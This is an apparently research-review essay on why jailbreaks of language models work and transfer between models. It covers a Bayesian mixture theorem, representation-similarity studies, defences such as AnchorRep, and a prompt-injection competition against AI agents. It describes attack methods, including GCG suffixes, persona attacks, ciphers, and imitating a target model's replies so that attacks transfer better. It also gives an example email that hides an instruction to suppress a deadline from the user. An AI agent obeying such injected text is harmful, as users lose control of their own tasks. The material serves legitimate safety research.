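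Optimised suffixes also fit the prediction badly, since those Meade and colleagues obtained from Llama 2-7B failed on the much weaker Vicuna-7B. Near-random tokens do not resemble anything an ill-behaved author would write, and their effect probably comes from quirks of one model. The argument from shared sources suits long, readable prompts better, because two models are more likely to interpret them alike. A public competition with 13 AI agents has since measured transfer in both directions.

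### Whether real models add up evidence

Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on the chat version of Llama 2-13B. They could not extract a real P₋ from the model, so they fine-tuned a copy to make disagreeable statements and used its text as the prompt. The chat model's predictions converged on the copy's, and the chat model began to make disagreeable statements too. According to the fitted curve, the switch happens after about three sentences, close to what they observed.

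The result depended on formatting, however. The switch occurred when the chat template's turn markers separated the statements. With ordinary line breaks, the chat model resisted well enough for the team to use it as a stand-in for P₊ when estimating β. The amount of evidence a sentence provides therefore depends on its formatting as well as its content. The main test also concerned a personality trait and did not require the model to reveal dangerous information.

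Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues tested the log-odds formula more directly in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025). They gave Llama 3.1-8B up to 128 examples of an assistant answering like a person with a given trait, such as psychopathy or narcissism. With more examples, the probability of a matching answer rose slowly, then steeply, and then levelled off, as the formula predicts. Across five traits, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98 on data not used for fitting.

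But the evidence grew more slowly than in the worked example, as N^(1−d) for N examples with d above zero, so each further example added less than the one before. If evidence grew as the square root of N, jailbreaking the two models in the worked example would take 191 and 764 examples, so the stronger model would require four times as many as the weaker one instead of twice as many. An appendix by Wolf and colleagues extends the theorem to this slower growth, but the evidence must still keep growing. If it levelled off at 20 units, an attacker could jailbreak the model with a starting weight of one in a million, which needs 13.8 units, but never the one with a starting weight of one in a trillion, which needs 27.6.

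In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024), Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues fitted a similar formula to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1-8B. Instruction tuning had lowered the starting weight of unsafe behaviour, but enough examples in the prompt brought the behaviour back, which is the pattern the theorem assumes. Yet across seven instruction-tuned models, formulas with no Bayesian basis fitted the data about as well. Their average errors ranged from 0.160 to 0.168, compared with 0.163 for the Bayesian formula. Arora and colleagues therefore say they have not proved that language models reason in a Bayesian way.

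Evidence for exactly two sources is weaker. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, collected internal activations from Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text, while varying the examples in its prompt. A statistical model with two clusters fitted the activations better than models with one, three or four. But prompts with harmful examples and prompts with benign ones could produce two clusters in almost any language model, whether or not it contains two sources of text.

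A counterexample shows that the theorem relies on the mixture. If every sentence a model writes has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, harm is always possible, but no prompt makes it more likely. This model cannot be split into a persistently ill-behaved source with a fixed weight and a well-behaved remainder, because the probability of an unbroken run of harmful sentences approaches zero as the run gets longer. For the theorem to apply, harm must have a non-zero probability, and harmful text must also be evidence that more will follow.

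### Finding the prompt, removing the behaviour, filtering the reply

The theorem shows that a prompt exists, but an attacker still has to find it. Wolf and colleagues partly address this by proving that, under one further assumption, most sufficiently long texts drawn from P₋ will work. The search is then easy for anyone who can sample from P₋ or a good imitation of it. An attacker can create an imitation by fine-tuning an open model, as Wolf and colleagues did in their experiment. If the model is closed, the attacker needs text from another model to carry enough evidence, so success again depends on transfer.

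The theorem might also not apply if a developer removes a behaviour altogether. Arora and colleagues examined this in small models trained on artificial data from five known sources. Light fine-tuning on one source mainly changed the starting weight the models gave each source, and the models kept what they knew about the other four. Heavier fine-tuning reduced that knowledge as well, but larger models needed more fine-tuning before this happened. Removal is therefore possible in principle, though the experiment is little help in estimating how much training a commercial model would need. Removing specific information may also be enough, because a model that has never learned a dangerous procedure cannot describe it accurately, even if a prompt gets it to try.

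Filters can also avoid the theorem's conclusion, because the theorem describes only the model's own distribution of text. In the theory, choosing the best of n replies fails because the prompt shifts all n replies towards P₋. A separate filter that reads only the finished reply and replaces harmful ones with a fixed refusal need not have this weakness, because its errors may depend on the reply in ways unrelated to α or β.

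Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, argue that filters with limited computing power will still let some harm through. They cite cryptographic constructions in which a powerful model can recover a harmful meaning that no efficient filter can detect. In their own tests, more filtering reduced the rate of harmful output from every model, but the rate levelled off above zero. However, they counted harm with a keyword rule, which can also flag harmless replies. If a rule wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, even a perfectly safe system will appear to produce harmful output 1% of the time.

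### The claim that jailbreaks cannot be fixed

The theorem came up in a dispute in the comments on *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* (2026), a forum post by Andreoletti. One commenter called the theorem solid mathematical proof that jailbreaking "cannot be fixed, only made incrementally harder". The commenter also initially claimed that a prompt could bring the probability of any possible behaviour as close to 1 as desired, but withdrew that claim after rereading the paper.

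The theorem concerns a kind of behaviour rather than a particular string, although the prompt in its proof does consist of text from the ill-behaved source. A critic therefore understated it by replying that it shows only that a model can repeat what it has already said. The critic's stronger objection is that every password-protected system has an input that opens it, and passwords are useful because that input is too hard to find. Whether jailbreaks are fixable in this practical sense depends on how hard they are to find, which the theorem does not measure. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic was still maintaining in June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for its Claude Mythos model. That claim could be true even if the theorem applies to the model, because it concerns only what attackers have found.

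Other impossibility results have similar gaps. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) proves that no single setting of a model's parameters can exactly follow one rule on harmful inputs and a different rule on benign ones. The proof relies on the fact that if two very smooth functions agree on a small region, they agree everywhere in the connected space around it. It does not rule out a model that comes extremely close to following both rules. *Mission Impossible* (2024) assumes an attacker can shift the model's output distribution by a certain amount, and shows that the chance of finding a jailbreak rises with that amount. How far prompts shift a particular model has to be measured. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that every checker misses some truths, to AI security. If the extension holds, no safeguard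 is perfect, but a safeguard may still fail too rarely to help an attacker much.

None of these results rules out practical progress. *Do not write jailbreak papers*, a 2025 essay on ICLR Blogposts, accepts that AI systems are becoming more robust in use. It attributes most of the gain to the extra components around closed models and says that worst-case robustness remains unsolved.

### Jailbreaks as evidence of misaligned goals

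Andreoletti's post instead attributes the persistence of jailbreaks to inner misalignment, in which a model trained to behave well learns a different objective from the intended one. Andreoletti argues that the training signal was clear, because nobody rewarded instructions for making nerve agents. Companies also had strong reasons to fix the problem, and the models apparently recognize that the requests are harmful even while complying. Andreoletti concludes that the models must have learned narrow substitutes for the rule against helping people cause serious harm, and that these substitutes fail when a request looks unfamiliar.

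In experiments on internal activations, some jailbreaks suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful, which partly supports the premise about knowledge. But a model that imitates a mixture of sources would show the same pattern, because it has to represent harm to imitate an author who intends it. Safety training that covers too few kinds of request would also fail on unfamiliar ones, even if the model had no objective of its own. Jailbreaks are therefore good evidence that refusal has not generalised as developers intended, but much weaker evidence that the model is pursuing some other goal.

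Several commenters preferred to apply the word "aligned" to the characters that a model can play. On this view, a role-play jailbreak leaves the helpful assistant unchanged and brings in another character, while a false story about special circumstances only deceives the assistant. The role-play case closely resembles a shift of weight from P₊ to P₋. Andreoletti replied that what matters is whether the whole model is safe, whichever character it plays, and that jailbreaks show how easily an attacker can displace the assistant character.

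### What comes from prediction and what from safety training

The theorem applies to any distribution over texts that meets its assumptions, whether or not the model writes one token at a time. Next-token prediction matters because it tends to produce such distributions. A model trained on text from many kinds of author predicts better if it infers from the context which kind produced the text. When text actually comes from two sources, the log-odds formula describes the best possible predictor. The same ability therefore lets a model continue a legal contract as a contract and a harmful text as a harmful text.

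How much of this remains depends on safety training. Safe and unsafe versions of a model differ mainly in the probabilities they assign to the first few tokens of a reply. Ordinary safety training seems to have lowered α in the mixture and left P₋ nearly unchanged, so a harmful context still leads to the old continuation. Bach and colleagues attribute the weakness to autoregressive training itself, because supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO all build their loss from a sequence of token predictions.

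Training on next-token prediction can also teach a model to stop partway through a harmful answer, as recovery training did with Llama 2-7B. After such training, a harmful passage is weaker evidence that more harm will follow, because the training examples included refusals after such passages. Training can also change where in a response the model decides whether to comply. Ma and colleagues compared their model, which assesses the user's intent before it answers, with a version that lacked their training. The two models' predictions differed throughout the written assessment, differed most around the decision to comply or refuse, and converged again afterwards.

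Next-token prediction makes a model follow its context, and the training examples determine what it does when that context is harmful. Lyu and colleagues found that these examples protect the model best in contexts that resemble them.

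## Twenty open models and 33 attacks: similarity of internal representations as a predictor of transfer

Language models learn the same task from much the same text, so they may represent text internally in similar ways. To test whether this similarity explains why some jailbreaks transfer, Angell and colleagues tried the same 33 attacks on 20 open models. A jailbreak was more likely to transfer if it worked strongly on the source model and if the two models represented ordinary text similarly. They conclude that transfer comes from shared representations rather than flaws in safety training. Their evidence that representations matter is fairly good, but their main measure doesn't account for how often the target model complies, which is what safety training mostly changes.

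### Ready-made attacks and two million replies

The models belong to Meta's Llama 3, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 families and have between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. The attacks come from a collection published with the StrongREJECT judge, which applies 33 strategies to 313 harmful requests, for a total of 10,329 prompts. Some strategies rewrite the request persuasively or wrap it in a role play, some encode it, and two add GCG suffixes that other researchers had published. Nobody adapted these prompts to the 20 models, so "transfer" has a looser meaning here than in a suffix search. It means that when a ready-made prompt works on one model, it also works on another.

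Each model gave ten replies to every prompt, about two million in all. Angell and colleagues measure a jailbreak's strength by its average score on the source model and its success by its highest score on the target model. Nine refusals scored 0 and one answer scored 0.9 would give a strength of 0.09 on the source or a success of 0.9 on the target.

For nearly one prompt in five, the scores of the ten replies ranged from 0 to 1, so a single reply would have been unreliable. Even ten may be too few. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) called that number "nowhere near enough" for rare harmful answers.

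### Comparing models by their nearest neighbours

Researchers cannot compare the activation vectors of two models directly, because the vectors may differ in length and their coordinates have no common meaning. They can compare which prompts each model places close together. Angell and colleagues gave every model the same 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded the vector at the last token of each, four fifths of the way through the layers. For each instruction, they then listed the 100 others with the closest vectors. If a link runs from each prompt to each of its nearest neighbours, the similarity of two models is

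similarity = links found in both models / links found in at least one

In an invented example with four prompts and one neighbour each, model A groups the prompts mainly by form and model B groups them mainly by topic.

| Prompt | Nearest in model A | Nearest in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | Cake recipe | Poem about bread |
| Cake recipe | Bread recipe | Bread recipe |
| Poem about bread | Poem about rain | Bread recipe |
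| Poem about rain | Poem about bread | Poem about bread |

The two models have two links in common, from the cake recipe and from the poem about rain. Together they have six different links, so their similarity is 2/6, or 0.33. With 100 neighbours per prompt, a similarity of 0.28 means two models share about 44 of them on average, and 0.5 means they share about 67. Two unrelated models would share about one. Angell and colleagues rarely saw values above 0.5.

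The researchers measured the similarity of internal representations on harmless instructions so that refusals would not influence the results. They chose the layer that best predicted transfer, which may make the relationship look slightly stronger than it is.

### Similar pairs and transferable attacks

Angell and colleagues used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to measure how well a prompt's strength on the source predicts its success on the target. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeds on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that fails, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every successful prompt was stronger on the source than every failed one.

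The 20 models form 380 ordered pairs, but the analysis averages the AUROC over both directions, which leaves 190 values. No highly similar pair had a low AUROC, while less similar pairs varied, some high and some low. High similarity therefore seems sufficient for a high AUROC, at least among these models, but not necessary. Angell described the overall correlation as loose.

The correlation was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which Angell and colleagues take as a sign that the effect grows with scale. But only six of the 20 models are that large. They form 15 pairs, three of which consist of two 70-billion-parameter Llama models.

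*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, the final version of the work, also reports that persona-style attacks transferred far more often than ciphers. In the talk, Angell used the term "persona-based" for prompts that present the request as hypothetical or educational, or appeal to authority. Ciphers change the spelling or encoding of the request, for instance by removing its vowels. The paper suggests that attacks in natural language exploit representations that models share, while ciphers depend on quirks of particular models.

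Differences in ability could produce the same pattern. In one of Angell's examples, a model misread a request written without vowels and answered a harmless question instead. Such a reply scores close to zero even if the model's safeguards did nothing to block the request. GPT-3.5 Turbo likewise seemed unable to decode Base64 requests in tests by Wei and colleagues. A cipher may therefore transfer between two capable models but fail on a small one, and several of the 20 models have 3 billion parameters or fewer.

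Persona attacks do not work on every model either. Angell estimates that one well-known role-play prompt was highly effective on only three to six of the 20 models.

### Within and across model families

Similar models usually came from the same family. Models in a family often share training data and probably much of their safety training, and developers sometimes train the smaller ones on the outputs of the larger ones. A jailbreak that works on two Llama models may therefore exploit a common representation of text or a common gap in Meta's safety data, and the correlation alone doesn't show which.

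*AnchorRep* analyses pairs of models within a family separately from pairs across families. It uses the actual success rates of transferred GCG suffixes and a different measure of similarity, centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between harmful prompts in one model's representations with those in another's. Among 13 models in three families, the rank correlation between similarity and transfer was +0.91 within families and −0.34 across them. Three other measures of similarity gave the same pattern, with correlations of +0.57 to +0.74 within families and −0.30 to −0.69 across them.

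The negative correlations limit the use of similarity as a predictor. An attacker who prepares a jailbreak on an open model for use against another company's closed model is working across model families, where suffixes did not transfer more often between more similar models. The correlations probably do not mean that similarity protects a model. If almost any suffix works on a few targets and almost none works on others, the target's robustness can affect transfer more than its similarity to the source does.

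Within a model family, transfer can be predicted for individual prompts. *One Leak Away* (2025) examined models that developers had fine-tuned from the chat version of Llama 2-7B. It trained simple classifiers to predict, from the original model's activations, whether a jailbreak would work on a fine-tuned descendant. It also used these signals to design attacks. On a descendant that the classifiers had not seen, accuracy reached about 75% or more from the fifteenth layer onward. This accuracy means less if most prompts have the same outcome, since always guessing that outcome would also score well. Still, the result suggests that fine-tuned models inherit some weaknesses from the model they started from.

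### Training one model on another's harmless replies

Angell and colleagues tested whether raising similarity would raise transfer. They took three pairs of models from different families and trained a student model to imitate a teacher's replies to harmless instructions. They never used the teacher's replies to harmful requests, but they did include harmful requests paired with the student's own refusals. Without these, Angell said, the training would have broken the student's safeguards.

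Similarity rose quickly in all three pairs and then levelled off. The largest gain was from 0.28 to 0.42, with Gemma 2-27B as the teacher and Qwen2.5-14B as the student. By the calculation above, the two models then shared about 59 of 100 neighbours, up from 44. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. Training a model on replies from another model in its own family had almost no effect on similarity.

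In the first test of transfer, Angell and colleagues selected the prompts from the fixed set of 10,329 that were strong on the student and averaged their success scores on the teacher. This average rose in all three pairs as training went on, most clearly for the strongest prompts.

Training changed only the student's responses, and therefore which prompts were selected. The prompts themselves and the teacher stayed the same, so no prompt became more effective on the teacher. Suppose that 1,000 prompts are strong on the student and average 0.30 on the teacher, and that 300 of them belong to one role-play attack that never works on the teacher. If the student also learns to resist that attack, the remaining 700 prompts average 0.43 on the teacher. The student now better predicts what works on the teacher, which is useful to an attacker, but its training has not created any new vulnerability.

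In one pair of models, the well-known role-play prompt had an average strength of almost 0.9 on Qwen2.5-7B and was much weaker on Llama 3.1-8B. After training on Llama's harmless replies, Qwen resisted the prompt far better. A listener at the talk asked whether Qwen had learned this from Llama or any further training would have had the same effect. Angell answered that there wasn't enough evidence to tell.

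The second test is more informative about new attacks. Angell and colleagues used GCG to search for suffixes on each student before and after its training, kept those that worked on the student, and tried them on the teacher. Suffixes from the trained students transferred better in every comparison. According to Angell, the relative gain was marginal for the smallest models, nearly 50% for the next pair, and even larger for the biggest.

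This is good evidence that imitating a target's harmless replies helps an attacker. It is weaker evidence that similarity is the reason, because imitation also changes a student's style, opening words and safeguards. Training the same student on a third model's replies would have been a useful control. Imitation can also fail as an attack method. Suffixes that Meade and colleagues found on DistilLlama2 had almost no effect on its teacher, Llama 2-7B.

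### A high AUROC with little transfer

The AUROC depends only on how the source ranks the prompts that succeed on the target against those that fail, not on how many succeed. A target jailbroken by 1% of prompts can therefore have as high an AUROC as one jailbroken by 20%.

Suppose that each of 10,000 prompts either always works on a given model or never does, and that 2,000 of them work on the source. The table shows two possible targets.

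| | Weak target | Robust target |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that work on the target | 2,000 | 100 |
| Of these, prompts that also work on the source | 1,700 | 100 |
| AUROC | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Share of the source's jailbreaks that transfer | 85% | 5% |

Every prompt that succeeds on the robust target also works on the source, but so do 1,900 of the 9,900 prompts that fail on the target. A successful prompt therefore outscores a failed one on the source 81% of the time and ties with it 19% of the time, which gives an AUROC of 0.90. Success on the source predicts success on both targets about equally well, but 17 times as many of the source's jailbreaks transfer to the weak target as to the robust one.

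In the opposite direction, all 100 jailbreaks that work on the robust model also work on the weaker one, yet the AUROC is only 0.53. This is because 1,900 of the 2,000 prompts that work on the weaker model fail on the robust one, so they get the same score there as the prompts that fail on both. In real data, averaging over ten replies would break some of these ties and probably raise the AUROC. Even so, the measure can be high when 5% of jailbreaks transfer and low when all of them do, and averaging the two directions hides the difference.

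The findings of Angell and colleagues are thus compatible with the near-zero transfer to preference-optimised models that Meade and colleagues found. Very few prompts may work on a strong model, and those few may be exactly the ones that work best on weaker models. Angell said that jailbreak success rates in the study were "actually pretty low". If no prompt works on a target, as with most suffixes on Llama 2-7B (which was not among the 20 models), the AUROC is undefined because there are no successes to rank.

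This also weakens the conclusion about safety training. The first version of the paper says that jailbreaks do not succeed merely because safety training fails to generalise. The final version goes further and describes transfer as a consequence of aligned representations "rather than a fragile byproduct of safety training". But the main effect of safety training is to reduce the number of prompts that work, which the AUROC does not measure. If better training cut the number of successful prompts against a target from 2,000 to 100, the AUROC could stay the same.

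The listener at Angell's talk raised a similar objection: a Llama model would represent harmless text almost identically before and after refusal training, yet respond to harmful requests completely differently. Angell accepted that such a counterexample was possible, but replied that harmless prompts are a weak basis for predicting jailbreaks, which makes it more impressive that they predict anything. This is a fair defence of the correlation, but it does not show that safety training matters little, and the counterexample is exactly the case of a weakly and a strongly aligned model with the same pretraining.

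The evidence so far suggests that shared representations help determine which jailbreaks work on both of two models, while safety training strongly affects how many work at all. Angell and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely only on safeguards inside the model, and they recommend separate classifiers to check its inputs and outputs. That advice does not depend on the stronger claim.

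### Attacks on text and attacks on activations

If transfer depends on internal representations, an attack that acts on them directly might be expected to transfer well. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, found the opposite. They began with two simple networks that give the same output for every input but represent the input differently:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

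g(x) = (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x))

Here φ(x) is the first network's representation of the input x, the vector w turns it into an output, and Q is an invertible matrix. Q cancels out, so f(x) and g(x) are always equal. Any change to the input therefore has the same effect on both outputs.

An attack can also add a vector δ to the representation instead of changing the input. The first network's output then changes by w · δ, but the second's changes by w · (Qδ). If Q rotates the space by 90 degrees, an attack that changes the first network's output as much as possible can leave the second's unchanged. For a random rotation in H dimensions, the same attack is as likely to move the second network's output in the opposite direction as in the same one, and the average size of its effect relative to the first is about √(2/(πH)). With 4,096 dimensions, as in Llama 3-8B, that is about 1.2%.

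Gupta and colleagues tested the idea on eight language models. They optimised 80 vectors that are inserted directly before the request and don't correspond to any words. These "soft prompts" could jailbreak the model they were optimised on, but almost never worked on other models with vectors of the same length, except those with closely matching geometry. The team also searched for text attacks, in the form of GCG suffixes, on pairs of models that accept both images and text, and tried them on 14 others. By contrast, the success of these attacks ranged from 0% to 100%, and seemed higher when the target used the same underlying language model as the source.

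Earlier researchers had found that image jailbreaks hardly transfer between such models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a later version of the work, attributes this to how the models process images. Each model uses its own component to convert images into vectors, so an adversarial image acts much like an attack on activations, whereas text reaches every model as discrete tokens.

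The two teams mean different things by "similar representations". A rotation leaves all distances unchanged, so the nearest-neighbour measure would give the two rotated networks a perfect similarity of 1, although attacks on their activations do not transfer. A matrix that stretches the space can change which prompts are neighbours without changing any output, and text attacks would then transfer perfectly between two models with low similarity. Shared representations are therefore not strictly necessary for text jailbreaks to transfer, as long as the models respond to the attack in the same way.

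That condition also makes the proof largely uninformative about upward transfer. The two networks in the proof agree on every input, including harmful ones, but a weakly and a strongly aligned model differ on harmful inputs, however similar they are on others.

### What different jailbreaks have in common

A related question is whether different kinds of jailbreak exploit the same weakness within one model. If they do, a strongly aligned model that has closed that weakness should resist many of them at once. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, collected 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. For each effective type, they calculated

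v = mean activation with the jailbreak − mean activation of the plain request

at the last token of the instruction, in a middle layer. In four models that were easy to jailbreak, the vectors for different types pointed in broadly similar directions. Their average cosine similarity was between 0.49 and 0.66, depending on the model.

To test whether the similarity mattered, the team took jailbreaks that had succeeded and subtracted the vector of a different type from the model's activations. Success rates fell substantially in all four models, and Qwen1.5-14B consistently refused again. Random vectors of the same length had much less effect. Even the vector for GCG suffixes, which read as nonsense, helped against jailbreaks written in ordinary language.

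Part of the similarity may come from how Ball and colleagues built the vectors. They computed every vector by subtracting the activations for the same plain requests, which makes even unrelated directions look alike. If the activations for two jailbreaks and the plain request varied independently and by equal amounts, the expected cosine would be 0.5. As a control, they built a vector the same way for requests translated into Italian, and it was much less similar to the others. But translation may change the activations only slightly, so the control is imperfect.

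The subtraction test is stronger evidence, but it allows a modest interpretation. Subtracting any of these vectors moves the activations back towards those of a plain harmful request, which the model has learned to refuse. The jailbreaks may share only the effect of making a request look unlike those in the safety training. That would fit Wei and colleagues' account of mismatched generalisation, and it would make safety training part of the explanation after all.

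Ball and colleagues looked for a more specific mechanism and found that effective jailbreaks usually lowered the model's internal signal of harm, but the size of the drop did not clearly predict how well a jailbreak worked. Removing the harm direction from the vectors also reduced their similarity only a little, so the vectors must have something else in common. Angell, by contrast, suspects that there are several mechanisms, with suffixes mainly suppressing the refusal direction and persona attacks exploiting the conflict between the model's training to be helpful and its training to be harmless.

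Most of the selected jailbreaks succeeded on fewer than 20% of requests to three strongly aligned Llama models. For the few attacks that did work, subtracting the vector for one jailbreak type again prevented the other types from succeeding. Strongly and weakly aligned models may therefore fail in a similar way, even though the strongly aligned ones fail much less often. Ball and colleagues calculated all vectors separately for each model, so they did not test whether the shared component is the same across models.

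### Moving representations apart

If similar representations let attacks transfer, making a model's representations less like those of other models should protect it. *AnchorRep* tries this with a small set of added parameters. Training lowers the CKA similarity between the defended model and a fixed "anchor" model on 30 harmful prompts, without using any attacks. Other loss terms pull harmful prompts towards a refusal direction and keep the model's behaviour on harmless text close to the original.

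The team tested five defended models from four families against 2,000 GCG prompts, 100 from each of 20 source models. At most 1.1% of transferred attacks succeeded on any defended model, and none did on Vicuna-7B or Phi-3-medium. The success rate fell most on Mistral-7B, from 36% to 1.1%. The defended models produced no garbled replies to harmless requests. On one test of harmless requests that sound harmful, refusal rates changed by between −7.7 and +6.2 percentage points. But on another such test, Vicuna's refusal rate rose by 12.8 points.

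The defence works less well when the attacker can optimise against the defended model. Across 25 combinations of five kinds of direct attack and five models, the defence lowered the success rate in 21 and raised it in none. But attacks on the model's input vectors still succeeded in 40% to 88% of cases on the two largest models. TAP, which rewords requests, still succeeded on 42% of requests to Llama 3-8B, down from 50%. A method aimed at shared geometry is thus least reliable against changes of meaning, and Angell and colleagues found that persuasive rewriting transfers best.

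Some defended models also answered harmful requests fluently but without usable content, for example by describing an invented device. *AnchorRep* calls this hollow compliance. The team checked apparent jailbreaks by hand and did not count such replies as successes. The defence therefore sometimes makes replies harmless without restoring refusal.

An experiment on Mistral, in which the team varied only the weight of the separation term in the loss, suggests that the separation itself did not stop the attacks. If so, the method's success does not support the theory of shared representations.

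| Weight on separation | Similarity to the anchor on harmful prompts | Success of transferred attacks | Change in refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.0% | +32.4 points |
| Weak | 0.54 | 0.0% | +76.4 points |
| Chosen setting | 0.28 | 1.1% | +4.1 points |
| Strong | 0.20 | 0.5% | +49.0 points |

Transfer stopped completely in the version trained without separation, although it still represented harmful prompts much as the anchor did, with about twice the similarity measured in the chosen setting. The other training terms, which teach the model to refuse, had changed its responses to those prompts enough to block the same suffixes. They also made it refuse far too many harmless requests. *AnchorRep* describes separation as the core of the protection, but in this experiment, at the chosen weight, it mainly served to remove most of those unnecessary refusals.

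## Thirteen AI agents in a public competition: transfer from robust to weak models and back

Earlier transfer studies mostly took their attacks from automated searches or fixed collections of prompts. In a public competition, 464 people wrote attacks by hand against 13 models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) replayed a sample of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had beaten the most robust model worked about half the time or more on the others, while attacks that had beaten weak models almost never worked on the most robust one. Dziemian and colleagues think the two groups of attacks exploit different kinds of weakness, but the same pattern would appear if the attacks differed only in strength.

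### An instruction hidden in an email

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to read email, edit code or click on web pages. The competition's attacks were indirect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that the agent reads. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The inbox contains a fake marketing email with a hidden instruction to mark an email about a critical contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the agent follows this instruction, the user misses the deadline.

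In an ordinary jailbreak, the user wants the forbidden output, and the model can refuse because of what the request asks for. The user does nothing wrong in an indirect injection, as Dziemian (2026) notes in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*. If the injected instruction is in an email, the agent has to ignore it because of where it came from, even though the email and the user's request reach the model in the same sequence of tokens. A model could therefore be good at refusing harmful requests and still be easy to hijack.

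The competition is thus only indirect evidence about how jailbreaks that produce harmful text transfer to commercial models. But both kinds of attack have to overcome training that teaches a model not to follow certain instructions in its context. The competition also ranked models by how well they resisted attacks that people adapted to each model, not by how often they refused plain requests.

### How the competition worked

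Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran the competition over three weeks with a prize pool of $40,000. It designed the 41 scenarios with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. In 18 scenarios the agent called tools such as an email or shopping service, in 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a graphical interface. Each scenario began with a prepared conversation that had one gap for the attacker's text. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to make the agent take. The agent then had a single turn, in which it could call several tools.

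An attack usually had to pass two judges, a program and a language model. The program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. The language model scored the agent's final message from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and every score had to exceed 7. One criterion was always that the message gave no sign of the injection or the harmful action. Nine scenarios used only one of the two judges.

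Participants made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and succeeded with 8,648. The success rate over all attempts, submitted or not, ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37, not counting four scenarios from a pilot round.

More capable models were not reliably more robust. The correlation between attack success rates and scores on a difficult science test was −0.31, which could easily be chance with 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had similar scores on that test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Within the Claude family, though, the success rate fell from 1.3% for Haiku 4.5 to 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5, the most capable of the three.

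Dziemian and colleagues describe these rates as an upper bound on what a one-turn attack can achieve, because real attackers seldom see the agent's conversation or know its tools. They also asked providers to turn off any filters around the models, so the results don't reflect the protections that a commercial service may add.

### Replaying 2,679 attacks

To test transfer, Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. They ran each attack once, unchanged, on all 13 models and two others, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 without reasoning. Four of the 15 models cannot process images, so they received only the 2,449 attacks from scenarios without a graphical interface.

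The success rates were much higher than in the competition, because every attack had already worked at least once. They ranged from 2.5% on Opus 4.5 to 53% on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B. The table shows how the results depended on the model each attack originally worked on.

| Source model | Attacks replayed | Success on Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50% (rerun) | 44–81% |
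| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | Over 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

The overall figure for Opus 4.5 overstates upward transfer because it includes reruns of the attacks that had originally beaten it. The 2.5% rate amounts to about 67 successes, of which at least 22 came from Opus's own 44 attacks and at least 16 from Sonnet's. The 2,485 attacks from the other 11 models therefore succeeded at most 29 times, or 1.2%. During the competition, 0.5% of all attempts on Opus had succeeded. An attack that had already beaten another model was thus at best somewhat more likely to succeed than a typical new attempt, and an attack that had beaten Qwen3 VL had no visible advantage.

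The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which contributed to the analysis, wrote in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that attacks on more robust models were particularly likely to transfer to less robust ones, "but not the other way around". That is slightly too strong, because Sonnet's attacks sometimes worked on Opus. Dziemian overstates how well attacks transfer from the most robust model, writing that an attacker who cracks it can probably crack everything. An attack that worked on Opus had a 44% to 81% chance of working on each of the other models, so it could easily fail on several of them.

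### Deeper weaknesses or stronger attacks

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack can overcome strong safety training only by exploiting a basic weakness in how models follow instructions. Other models share that weakness, so the attack transfers widely. Attacks on vulnerable models can use simpler tricks that more robust models resist.

A simpler explanation would be that attacks differ only in strength, and models only in how strong an attack they can withstand. In an invented example, participants try the same 1,000 attacks on three models. Eighty work on the weak model, 30 of those also work on the middle one, and 5 of those 30 also work on the robust one.

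| Attacks that beat | Success on robust model | Success on middle model | Success on weak model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust model (5) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Middle model (30) | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Weak model (80) | 6% | 38% | 100% |

The table has the same triangular pattern as the competition's results, although all the attacks may exploit the same weakness. The five attacks on the robust model all transfer because only the strongest attacks could beat it. Wolf and colleagues' log-odds formula gives the same asymmetry for two models that differ only in the starting weight of bad behaviour.

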